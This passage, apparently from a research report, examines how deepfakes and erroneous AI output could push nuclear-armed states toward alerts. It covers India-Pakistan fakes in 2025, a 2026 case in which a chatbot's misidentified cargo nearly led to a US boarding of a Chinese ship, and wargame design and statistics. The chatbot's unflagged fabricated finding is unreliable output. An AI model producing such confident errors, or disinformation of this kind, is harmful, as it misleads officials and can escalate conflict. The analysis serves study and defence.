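The video could have made the public more willing to stop fighting or less willing. Indians who believed that Pakistan had admitted losses might have been satisfied and accepted a ceasefire. In BASIC's simulation in Bahrain, the fighting stopped partly because each team thought it could claim victory at home. But people who think they are winning may also want to keep fighting, and Pakistanis who believed the video might have wanted revenge.

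Players in the 2019 CSIS exercises worried that pictures of a lost aircraft could force the president to respond. A convincing fake can put a government under the same pressure when it has lost nothing, or before anyone has established what it lost.

### SIPRI's assessment of the nuclear risk

Wan, who directs SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction, concludes that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict". He considers a direct nuclear confrontation between India and Pakistan a possible result.

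The published evidence for this strong claim is thin. Wan cites a magazine article about the online side of the conflict and a newspaper report of remarks by India's Chief of Defence Staff. He does not name a fake that changed a decision or explain how one could have led to a nuclear confrontation. He also warns that similar efforts could "more successfully" obscure events on the battlefield in a future crisis, which implies that the fakes of 2025 had limited success.

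Other SIPRI publications have a different emphasis. In 2025 the institute warned about the combination of strikes on nuclear-related military sites and disinformation from third parties, according to ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis*. In that account, the disinformation mattered partly because real missiles were landing near sensitive places. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, as quoted in Newswav's *India, Pakistan developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems*, finds that India and Pakistan both took "deliberate steps to keep the conflict at the conventional level".

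The three statements don't directly contradict each other, because leaders can deliberately contain a real danger. But "easily" suggests that little prevented escalation, and two governments determined to avoid it are a considerable obstacle. The more cautious 2025 wording fits the public evidence better.

A single crisis that ends peacefully is compatible with both Wan's view and the view that the fakes made almost no difference. Even if the fakes had created a one-in-five chance of a nuclear confrontation, which would be an alarming risk, the crisis would still have had a four-in-five chance of ending without one.

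### Effects on military decisions

There appears to be no public evidence that any fake changed a military operation or a nuclear alert on either side in May 2025.

Indian officials have played down the nuclear danger in general. General Upendra Dwivedi, India's army chief, said in January 2026 that nuclear matters had not come up in telephone talks between the Indian and Pakistani heads of military operations. The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pakistan nuclear clash* also quotes him attributing the nuclear rhetoric to Pakistani politicians.

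His statement is useful but limited evidence, because a country can raise the readiness of its nuclear forces without mentioning it on the telephone, and an Indian general has reasons to present the crisis as under control. Governments also keep most details of nuclear readiness secret. The lack of public evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that a fake led to a nuclear attack or an announced alert, but a weaker reason to rule out a secret change in readiness.

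Fakes did have one reported effect on the armed forces: they took up time. General Anil Chauhan, India's Chief of Defence Staff, said that the military had devoted substantial resources to countering false stories. The headline of the newspaper report that Wan cites puts this at 15% of their time. The exercises on fabricated evidence did not measure this effect. Their players had only a few injects to discuss, whereas a real staff must sort through many reports while doing its other work.

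### How May 2025 compares with the exercises

The events of May 2025 fit one part of the Bahrain simulation well. The players worried that a nationalist press would leave leaders few options, and in the real crisis the mainstream media of both countries broadcast exaggerated and false claims of success. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Indian and Pakistani participants met nine months after the fighting, and their fears about the press may have come from the same events.

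In the simulation's most striking moment, a planted story about nuclear submarines worried one team more than the other side's actual nuclear moves did. No public evidence shows that a fake alarmed Indian or Pakistani leaders that much in 2025. The submarine story also differed from the altered video because it was about a coming attack, which leaders can't safely ignore, while the video was about aircraft that had supposedly already been lost.

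The May 2025 crisis also doesn't support Reality Defender's account of the NATO experiment, in which planners reportedly preferred one fabricated video to verified reports. The Indian military's efforts to counter false stories show that at least some officers were looking for fakes. But such efforts naturally focus on stories that harm one's own side. The altered video flattered India, and officers may be slower to check good news.

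The players in IST's first exercise, BOUNDAR(ies), trusted human sources more than machines. Distrust of machines would offer little protection against a video of this kind, because it looks like a human source. The viewer sees a general speaking, with no AI system or confidence score to raise suspicion.

Wan recommends that talks about new technology extend beyond nuclear command systems to the broader environment in which leaders make nuclear decisions. The altered video supports that advice, since it reached the public without involving a warning system. The American incident a year later also supports it, and in that case the false information came from inside the government.

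### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that an intelligence report had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly began planning an operation against the ship, according to CNN's story, which the local news station KESQ republished.

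The mistake began with intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. This came from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* recounts what happened next:

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the intelligence.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and misidentified the cargo.
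3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.
4. The analyst sent the report out.

Officials then treated the report as regular intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely. They called the operation off after finding that AI had helped to produce the report and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

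### How well supported the account is

CNN relied on four people, none of whom it named. Not all of them vouched for every detail, and the retellings differ on this. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes both the boarding party and the aircraft to all four. Gulf News' *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* gives a more exact breakdown:

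| Detail | Support in CNN's report |
| --- | --- |
| The military moved towards an operation against the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two other sources |
| The intelligence was "entirely false" and nearly started a war | One source |
| What the ship was carrying | CNN could not find out |
| Whether the chatbot was commercial or government-built | Unclear |

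CNN also did not give the ship's destination, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times. CNN's source may have known what the ship carried, but outsiders can't judge how bad the error was without that information. The chatbot might have invented the nuclear link, or it might have misread a real item with both civilian and military uses. The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, which goes a little further than CNN's finding that the chatbot misidentified the material.

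Many outlets repeated the story, but the accounts cited here all go back to CNN, so they are no more independent of each other than several screens fed by one computer. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* attributes the account to the "Department of War", the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, but quotes no official statement, so it doesn't confirm the story.

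The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP. Two days after CNN's report, Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* included comments from Chinese analysts but no statement from the Chinese government. On 2 October, Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) apparently still described the incident as "independently unverified". Its headline misdated the incident, which took place in the spring but was not reported until September. No official confirmation, denial or inquiry seems to have followed by early October.

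The main events are plausible, because four sources agreed that an operation was under way and chatbots often make this kind of error. The description of how close the two countries came to war is less well supported, because it is one person's judgement.

### How close it came to a nuclear alert

None of the published accounts reports a nuclear alert by the United States or China. The false report was about a supposed nuclear cargo and the spread of nuclear weapons, not an attack on the United States, and it prompted a conventional operation.

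Commentators disagree about how serious the incident was. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) argues that it could have led to human extinction and that the public debate has largely ignored it. The Maritime Executive thought a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident but, because officials stopped it in time, considered the episode a waste of resources.

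For Biddle's outcome to happen, US forces would still have had to board the ship, China would have had to respond with force, and the fighting would have had to grow until one side feared for its nuclear forces. Each step was possible, but nobody has shown that any was likely. The Maritime Executive's assessment fits the known facts better, although it may underestimate how alarming a boarding would have looked to Chinese leaders. They would have seen armed Americans seize a ship in the middle of a war, without knowing that a chatbot had made a mistake. Hidden accidents created the same problem in Payne's model-played simulations, because the opponent could see the action but not that it was unintended.

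The incident does resemble an alert, though, in that commanders put aircraft in the air before anyone had finished checking the intelligence, presumably because the planes could be called back. Strategic Air Command's crews started their engines for much the same reason in June 1980. Players in the International Crisis Wargame were also far more willing to raise an alert than to use nuclear weapons.

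### Distrust of AI that nobody could see

In the 2026 ship incident, real officials accepted an AI conclusion and began to act on it. This appears to contradict the main result of BOUNDAR(ies), where officials tended to discount information from AI.

But those officials apparently did not know that they were reading a chatbot's conclusion. The report looked like any other, in a format that, according to Ynetnews, military decision-makers are used to trusting. Once they found out about the chatbot, they stopped the operation. That is roughly what one would expect based on the BOUNDAR(ies) players, but by then the officials had also learned that the conclusion was wrong.

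The incident is therefore compatible with the finding that officials distrust AI, but it contradicts the hope that this distrust will keep AI errors out of their decisions. In the exercises and experiments on trust, people knew when a machine was involved. The BOUNDAR(ies) players discussed systems that the organisers had described as AI. Horowitz and Kahn told the people in their aircraft experiment whether an algorithm or a human analyst was advising them. The students with the faulty deepfake detector knew the program's name and the complaint about it. None of these studies could show what happens when a report's format hides its origin.

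General distrust helps little in that case, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that standard intelligence reports are right 95% of the time on a certain kind of question, and that a chatbot's unchecked conclusions are right 60% of the time. If one report in ten contains such a conclusion but isn't labelled, the reports as a whole are right about 92% of the time. An officer who deeply distrusts chatbots, but can't tell which reports they helped to write, can only lower their trust in every report from 95% to 92%, even though the one they are reading may deserve only 60%.

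If half of all reports contained unmarked chatbot conclusions, the average would fall to about 78%. The officer would have good reason to be suspicious, but would also undervalue the sound reports. Undisclosed AI could therefore lead officials both to trust false intelligence and to dismiss true intelligence, the two errors that the BOUNDAR(ies) players feared.

Unlike the officials, the analyst knew about the chatbot and passed on its conclusion anyway. This looks like automation bias, and it contrasts with the distrust players showed in BOUNDAR(ies). Those players had AI researchers in the room who knew which questions to ask, while the accounts of the ship incident don't mention anyone who did this for the analyst. Still, one analyst's mistake can't show that analysts in general trust chatbots too much. Others may have caught similar errors that spring, and successful checks rarely make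 the news. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said comparable mistakes had happened before, but the retellings give no number.

The incident also shows the risk in combining sources, which the BOUNDAR(ies) players had worried about. A single piece of software identified the cargo, but because the chatbot drew on both public information and secret intercepts, its conclusion may have seemed to rest on two kinds of evidence. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Global Times that the answer was the traditional practice of checking information against multiple sources. This is sound advice if the sources are still separate when someone compares them.

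A technical expert in BOUNDAR(ies) had suggested using algorithms to raise hypotheses rather than confirm them. Under that approach, the chatbot's answer would have been a reason to ask another agency about the cargo. Instead, the standard format made the unchecked answer look like a finding that someone had already reviewed.

The case also casts doubt on a choice made in the 2019 CSIS exercises. Players readily approved AI analysis software, probably because it works at home on data that other systems have already collected. In 2026 a chatbot was used in just this way, and an armed party nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of its error. The CSIS teams had wanted operators to have high confidence in the software, but that would not have helped here if the analyst was confident but wrong.

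### Rules for chatbots and the final check

Commentators disagree about what went wrong. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the analyst had used the wrong kind of tool. He said the chatbot was not designed for targeting and "probably shouldn't have been used in the way that it was", according to The Western Journal.

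This explanation may be right, but requiring analysts to use approved software may not remove the risk. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Officials familiar with the systems also said that the government has no single standard for checking what AI produces. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for giving three million civilian and military staff access to AI models, at all levels of classification.

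The check that did work came very late, and the published accounts don't explain what prompted officials to look at the report again. If commanders always review the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the system worked as it should, but if someone merely happened to have doubts, the outcome depended on luck. An official inquiry could settle this, and the answer matters more for future policy than which chatbot was involved.

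Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, compares the incident with the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when Stanislav Petrov doubted his warning system. He argues that the American case shows the limits of relying on a human in the loop. The comparison is apt because Petrov had a reason for doubt that the officials who first read about the Chinese ship lacked. He knew that a new and little-tested system had produced the warning, whereas the report they read didn't show how the analyst had reached the conclusion.

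The outcome was better than in the deepfake exercise in Washington, where students reported on a suspect video without waiting for a human check. The American commanders may also have thought that a mistake was less dangerous than letting nuclear components through during a war with Iran, but a cargo ship takes days to cross a sea, so they had time to prepare the operation, read the report again and still call back the aircraft. The crew of an early-warning centre has minutes, and a false report in a familiar format would give them even less reason to spend those minutes checking it.

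## What these exercises can and cannot show

Each exercise in the table covers only part of the question of whether a false AI warning or fabricated evidence could lead to a nuclear alert. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes one in which groups at the European Leadership Network (ELN), which brings together serving and former European leaders, played through a nuclear crisis on a prototype computer simulation. Another, the Nuclear Biscuit, is a virtual-reality experiment in which each player acts as the American president and learns that missiles are approaching.

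| Exercise | Players | What the organisers varied | AI warning output | Fabricated evidence | Nuclear alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International Crisis Wargame, 2018–20 | 580 people in 115 groups | Cyber exploit and vulnerability, at random | None | None | Counted |
| CSIS surveillance exercises, 2019 | Nearly 150 people, eight sessions | China or North Korea scenario | None, but votes on AI analysis software | False GPS signals that crews had already spotted | Not covered |
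| Nuclear Biscuit, 2021 | Students and policy professionals, each as president | One experiment and two controlled observations | Missile warning, no AI mentioned | None mentioned | Launch only |
| BOUNDAR(ies), reported 2023 | Officials and AI researchers | More AI in each round | Discussed | Data poisoning, discussed | Not reported |
| CSIS rival-AI game, 2023 | 29 people, two versions | Knowledge of the rival's AI, at random | None | None | Not reported |
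| National Defense University game, 2023 | Students in seven roles | Nothing | Faulty deepfake detector | Suspect video | Not a nuclear scenario |
| US–China crisis game, reported 2024 | 214 experts in 48 teams | Accuracy of an AI weapon and crew training, at random | Accuracy figure only | None | Not an option |
| IST workshop, 2025 | About 60 people | Four imagined futures | Discussed | Discussed | Not reported |
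| BASIC simulations, 2026 | Indian and Pakistani participants, two games | Players swapped sides | None | False news story planted by one team | Described, not counted |
| ELN workshop, reported 2026 | Several groups of younger professionals | Deepfakes and bias warnings, in a fixed order | AI-assisted inputs | Deepfakes and misinformation | Escalation or de-escalation |
| Payne's tournament, 2026 | Three language models, 21 games | Scenario and deadline | Scripted intelligence warning | None | Part of a wider category |

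None of these exercises combines AI warning output, fabricated evidence and a count of alerts. The International Crisis Wargame comes closest on alerts, and the ELN workshop comes closest on AI and deepfakes. But every group at the workshop played the same versions in the same order. Anyone who wants to know whether a false AI warning leads to an alert has to piece the answer together from exercises with different players, scenarios and measures.

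### Missing and unfair comparisons

Players in BOUNDAR(ies) trusted human sources more than AI, but the exercise had no comparison group that received the same information from a human analyst. The players may have disliked the machine itself or what they heard about its data. Giving other groups identical reports under a human name could have distinguished between these explanations.

The ELN workshop compared each group with itself across three rounds. In the first round the groups handled the crisis with ordinary diplomacy and intelligence. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept all of these and added automatic warnings at points where bias might affect a decision. A group's temperament doesn't distort this comparison, because a cautious group is cautious in all three rounds.

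By the third round, every group had already played the same crisis twice, so any improvement in their decisions may have come from the bias warnings or simply from knowing the story. The organisers could have started half the groups with the deepfakes to help separate the deepfakes' effect from that of familiarity. Changing the order would work less well for the bias warnings, because players can't forget advice once they have read it.

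Even the results of a randomized comparison depend on the options players see. Sharon Weiner, who co-designed the Nuclear Biscuit, ran a survey experiment in which some people were offered only nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others were also offered the option not to launch. More people declined to launch when that option was listed, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Those who switched had mostly been choosing the strike with the fewest deaths. They could have refused every strike without being offered that option, but apparently didn't think of it.

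The response form in the International Crisis Wargame listed "nuclear alert", which reminded every group that an alert was possible. This does not undermine the comparison between versions, because all groups had the same form. The 33% alert rate is harder to apply outside the game, because a real cabinet has no such form and its military advisers decide which options to mention.

The wording of a briefing can influence players more than the list of available actions does. In one crisis in Payne's tournament, the model is told that when the alternative is national annihilation, "all options must be considered". A high rate of nuclear use after such a sentence is partly a result of its wording.

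### Why the group is the unit to count

The International Crisis Wargame had 580 players but only 115 decisions about alert in its first scenario, because each group handed in one plan. If one forceful player in a group persuades the other four, recording five people in favour of an alert counts the same opinion five times.

Statisticians have a standard correction for this. Suppose that N people play in groups of m, and that ρ measures how alike the members of a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than people from different groups, and 1 if they always give the same answer. The sample is then worth about this many independent people:

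N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For the alert decision, the correlation between answers within a group (ρ) is 1, since each group gave a single answer. With groups of five, the 580 players provide as much information as 116 independent people, almost exactly the number of groups. Players also answered a survey separately after the game, and ρ would be lower for those answers. If it were 0.3, the 580 players would provide as much information as about 264 independent people.

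Counting players instead of groups can make a weak result look strong. In the first scenario, alert rates differed between groups with and without a cyber exploit, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. An analyst who wrongly counted players would put the chance at about one in 200, and might conclude that cyber weapons cause nuclear alerts.

Counting players can overstate the number of independent observations, especially in the smaller exercises. The 29 players in the 2023 CSIS game talked in shared rooms, so the game produced somewhere between one independent observation per room and 29 in total. In the BASIC simulations, the false submarine story is a single event, regardless of how many people took part.

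Automated players may make wargames cheaper to run, but games played by one language model all share that model's habits. Automated players also predate language models. In the 1980s the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, built a wargame in which rule-based "Sams" and "Ivans" made the decisions for the two superpowers. According to a 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith, summarised in Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline*, the rules grew so complex that military staff could neither interpret nor control them, and they stopped using the system as a practical tool for decisions.

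### How many groups a test would need

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new procedure, such as a compulsory check of a second source, makes alerts less common. Without the procedure, 34% of groups go on alert, which is the higher of the two possible counts for the first scenario of the International Crisis Wargame. With it, the true rate is 20%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there. The standard formula uses 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for the 80% power:

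(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.34 × 0.66 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.34 − 0.20)² ≈ 154

The test needs about 154 groups in each version, or 308 in total, which is about 1,540 players at five to a group. The International Crisis Wargame had 115 groups divided among four versions, so a comparison of any two versions would have had about a 23% chance of detecting this effect. Dividing the groups evenly between two versions would have raised that chance to only about 40%.

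| Alert rate falls from 34% to | Groups needed in each version |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 43 |
| 20% | 154 |
| 25% | about 400 |
| 30% | about 2,130 |

A small change in the assumed starting rate affects how many groups are needed. If the rate is 33%, the likelier count, detecting a fall to 20% takes 177 groups in each version instead of 154. Recording when each group raised the alert and how far, rather than only whether it did, would help more than a better guess at the starting rate, because the organisers would learn more from every game.

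Surveys can recruit large samples more easily than wargames can. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports an online experiment in which 2,957 American adults read about a war with Iran and chose between a ground war and a nuclear strike. The researchers used 14 versions of the scenario, with about 200 to 245 people in each. They surveyed 2,504 of the participants on a single day in September 2024, more than four times as many people as played the International Crisis Wargame in about three years.

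### Who plays and what they expect

Few players in the International Crisis Wargame called themselves nuclear experts, and the ELN workshop drew on a network of younger professionals. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *Wargames as Data*, report that scholars disagree about how much players' expertise and seniority matter. Some think research on strategic decisions needs senior policymakers, while others see only small differences between them and the public. The West Point cadets relied on an algorithm's advice more sensibly than the public did, which is some direct evidence that the groups differ in how they trust machines. But expert players do not always make a game more realistic, because a newly elected president may know less about warning systems than most of the players in these games.

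Most players also came from Western countries. The International Crisis Wargame drew mainly on Americans, and the ELN participants came from Britain, the European Union, North America and Australia. The BASIC simulations are the clearest exception in the table. Chinese and Russian duty officers work under different procedures and may fear different things, so American players' alert rates are a poor guide to theirs.

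Using fictional countries only partly stops players from relying on their views of real ones. Reddie and colleagues found that players of SIGNAL, their nuclear escalation game, treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although the map had no such labels.

Low stakes are harder to fix, because a player who orders an alert goes home afterwards whatever happens. Reddie and colleagues suggest that the fixed script of the International Crisis Wargame may have made players less involved. The setting may matter too. In the second scenario, 70 of the 81 groups that met in person went on alert (86%), but only nine of the 16 that played online did (56%). That gap is more than twice the one between groups with and without the exploit. An invasion may feel less urgent on a screen at home, but the cause is uncertain. The online players were different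 people, and the online and in-person groups had gone on alert about equally often in the first scenario.

Players may also guess what a game is about. At the ELN workshop, the organisers openly invited participants, some of them behavioural scientists, to look for bias. The participants identified seven biases, including overconfidence and worst-case thinking, and Pogrebna and Paul regard the close match with earlier research as "empirical reinforcement". The match is weak support, because people who study bias, at a workshop on bias, would probably have named much the same ones without playing.

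Workshop participants also embraced the AI's output when it agreed with what they already thought and dismissed it when it didn't. One said that "the AI gave us confidence", while another complained that nobody knew what the system was optimising for. This finding needs the same caution, but if it holds more widely, it offers another explanation of why BOUNDAR(ies) found distrust of machines and other studies found automation bias. The same behaviour would also be dangerous in a warning centre, where officers would check an AI report of an attack least when they already expected one.

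Scripted AI errors also limit what these games can show. In the National Defense University game, students used a deepfake detector that the designers had decided in advance would fail. An operator in a real warning centre may have seen the software work for months. When the only important AI output in a game is wrong, distrust is always the right strategy, and experienced players may learn to expect the error. In a fair test, the software would be right most of the time.

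The name International Crisis Wargame did not reveal what the exercise was testing. A title containing "deepfake" or "AI error" would put players on guard in a way that no real crisis would, and the results would probably overstate how careful officials are.

### Results that outsiders can't check

Some of the most relevant games, such as Schneider's later series on early-warning networks, seem to have no published results. The available information about the NATO deepfake experiment comes from the company that made the videos. Governments also run their own games and keep the findings secret.

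Organisers steer many of the military's nuclear simulations away from escalation or stop them as soon as nuclear hostilities begin, according to Air University. A game that stops at the first nuclear strike can still record alerts, which usually come earlier. But if the control team calms a crisis because it looks dangerous, the players may never have to decide whether to go on alert, or may learn that the team will intervene if they decide badly.

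These gaps could bias the public record in either direction. Organisers have more reason to publicise a game that ended in disaster than one in which players checked the warning and did nothing. But a government that discovered a serious weakness in its own procedures would have good reason not to announce it.

### What games reveal that surveys miss

Surveys limit people to the answers the researchers have thought of, which is one reason to run wargames despite their small samples and artificial conditions. Participants in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, for example, could prefer a ground war or a nuclear strike, but they could not ask who had estimated the deaths, propose a ceasefire or call for another opinion.

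Players can do things the designers did not anticipate, and many of the most useful findings came about this way. Examples are the plans for predelegation in the International Crisis Wargame and the two meanings of "explainability" in BOUNDAR(ies). A questionnaire would probably have missed both, because its writers would have had to know what to ask.

Schneider and colleagues chose a game over a survey for similar reasons. Their players spent hours on the crisis and had to persuade each other, as a real leader's advisers do. The written plans and transcripts also helped show why a group acted as it did. They cite the strategist Thomas Schelling, who recalled that participants in his games came to see the crisis as "either real or as one that could be real". Reddie and colleagues add that people tend to answer surveys according to their ideals, which may differ from what they would do.

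Peter Rautenbach goes further in his European Leadership Network essay of August 2025. He writes that people in wargames behave more like their real counterparts, so the data reflect the real world better. This is plausible as a comparison with surveys, but there have been too few nuclear crises to test it. To show the power of games, he cites Proud Prophet, an American wargame of 1983 that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. It shocked the participants and contributed to a shift in US policy away from the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation. The policy may well have improved, but a single game can just as easily persuade officials of something false.

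A better argument for exercises is that it takes far fewer games to discover that people might make a certain decision than to measure how often they would. A single group can show that experienced people might hand launch authority to a lower commander. Finding out whether 5% or 50% of groups would do so takes many more games.

Reddie and colleagues describe a "trilemma" in which wargame designers must trade off analytical usefulness, realism and player engagement. A simple game with few options produces clean data but may bore its players or leave out something that would matter in a real crisis. A more detailed game holds their attention, but each added option increases the number of games needed for a clear result. Real crises provide realism and engagement, but they aren't designed for analysis, and much of the evidence about them stays secret.

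Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider, who have written about wargames as a research method, use the term "consequence-based outcomes" when players' moves have real consequences within the game. In such a game, one player's alert can frighten another, which was possible in the BASIC simulations but not in the International Crisis Wargame. But no two such games unfold in the same way, which makes them harder to compare.

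One solution is to use several methods in turn. The designers of Island Intercept, a cyber wargame about the South China Sea, had people play it repeatedly and used what they learned to write a survey experiment. Researchers studying AI warnings could likewise run a few open games to discover what officials do, then a larger experiment to measure how often they do it.

### Time pressure in the Nuclear Biscuit

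Tabletop players usually have hours to discuss a decision that a president might have to make in minutes. Weiner and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at IFSH, the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built the Nuclear Biscuit to reproduce some of that time pressure. The player puts on a headset, takes office as president and soon receives a warning of incoming missiles. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which took part in the project, the president has 15 minutes to decide whether to launch America's land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World* describes a choice of retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people.

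Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. Riles writes in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the notes to a podcast interview with Weiner, that two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons even after hearing that the alarm might be false. Riles gives the time for the decision as seven or eight minutes, which may be what remains after the briefing. Weiner and Kütt write in a summary for a seminar at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security that their results cast doubt on the assumption that a president would decide rationally under such conditions.

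The two-thirds figure doesn't show that the time limit caused the launches. Showing that would require a comparison with players who received the same warning but had more time. The list of options may also have contributed, as it did in Weiner's survey. Riles doesn't say how many people played or separate the students from the professionals.

Global Zero, one of the project's supporters, helped design the experience. In *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, it calls for an end to launch-on-warning, so it has an interest in showing that such decisions go badly. The best answer to that concern is to share the data openly. The researchers deposited transcripts of the players' actions and later interviews in April 2025, according to the archive entry for Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*. They delayed the release until 1 December 2025, four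 years after the last sessions.

Each participant in the headset exercise plays alone and counts as an independent case for statistical purposes, so 308 cases require 308 people, where teams of about five would require about 1,540. But nobody else can object to the participant's decision. Participants at the ELN workshop reported that confident speakers often influenced a decision more than the data did, and an exercise with a solitary president can't reproduce that.

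The Nuclear Biscuit also tests decisions about launch, a much graver step than an alert. To study alerts, its designers could let the president send bomber crews to their aircraft and wait for more information. Many people who would refuse to launch might send the crews at once, and the designers could record whether they did so before or after asking for a second source.

### A direct test

In his essay, Rautenbach recommends simple games that organisers can repeat dozens or hundreds of times while changing one or two things, such as whether players have AI decision support. A direct test of AI warnings and fabricated evidence could vary the two independently, which gives four versions of the game.

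In every version, software that merges satellite images and intercepted signals would warn players that an opponent's mobile missiles may be leaving their bases, always with the same confidence score. In half the games the opponent would be preparing to fire, and in the other half the software would have misread a routine exercise. The first screen would be identical in both cases, so players could tell them apart only by requesting more information, such as a new satellite image or the view of an analyst who had not seen the software's output. Each request would take several minutes of a 20-minute clock.

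Half the groups in each condition would also see fabricated news, for example a forged video in which the opponent's leader promises a strike. The four versions would answer different questions:

| | No fabricated news | Fabricated news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **True AI warning** | Do players act on a sound warning or distrust it? | If they spot the fake, do they also dismiss the true warning? |
| **False AI warning** | Do they check before they raise the alert? | Does the fake persuade them to skip the check? |

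The useful measure is the difference between the alert rates after true and false warnings. A low alert rate alone would not be a good result, because a group that never goes on alert would also ignore a real attack. If 80% of groups went on alert after a true warning and 75% after a false one, they would hardly be distinguishing between the two. Rates of 80% and 20% would show that checking worked. The organisers should also record which sources the players consulted, and whether they raised the alert before consulting them.

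The number of games needed depends on the question. Using the earlier rates of 34% and 20%, about 77 groups in each of the four versions, or 308 in all, could show whether fabricated news changes the alert rate on average. Comparing the two false-warning versions directly would take 154 groups per version, or 616 in all. Testing whether the news shrinks the gap in alert rates between true and false warnings by 14 points would take about 1,230. Recruiting that many groups of five is probably impractical, but 1,230 individual participants with headsets would be fewer than half the number who took part in the online survey about Iran. A few dozen group games could then show whether advisers make the problem better or worse.

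These four versions would not show whether players treat AI differently from people. To test that, the organisers would need to add groups that receive the same false warning from human analysts. Some groups could also read an AI conclusion in an ordinary intelligence report that doesn't mention the software, as American officers did before the Chinese ship was nearly boarded in 2026.

The players must not know the purpose in advance, so the organisers could recruit them for a study of crisis decisions in general. Princeton's ethics committee approved the Nuclear Biscuit studies under the title "National Security Crisis Decision Making", which mentions neither nuclear weapons nor false alarms. Before the main warning, the software should report several minor matters correctly so that players have some reason to trust it. Most of the news should also be true.

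Organisers who hide an exercise's purpose also take on duties. They should get players' written consent to a stressful exercise that may withhold some information. The debrief should begin by asking each player whether they suspected the warning or the news, and when. The organisers should then explain everything and allow players to withdraw their data. They should also collect the forged videos so that none can circulate outside the exercise. They would have to ask everyone to keep the purpose secret until the last group had played, which may be difficult in such a small profession.
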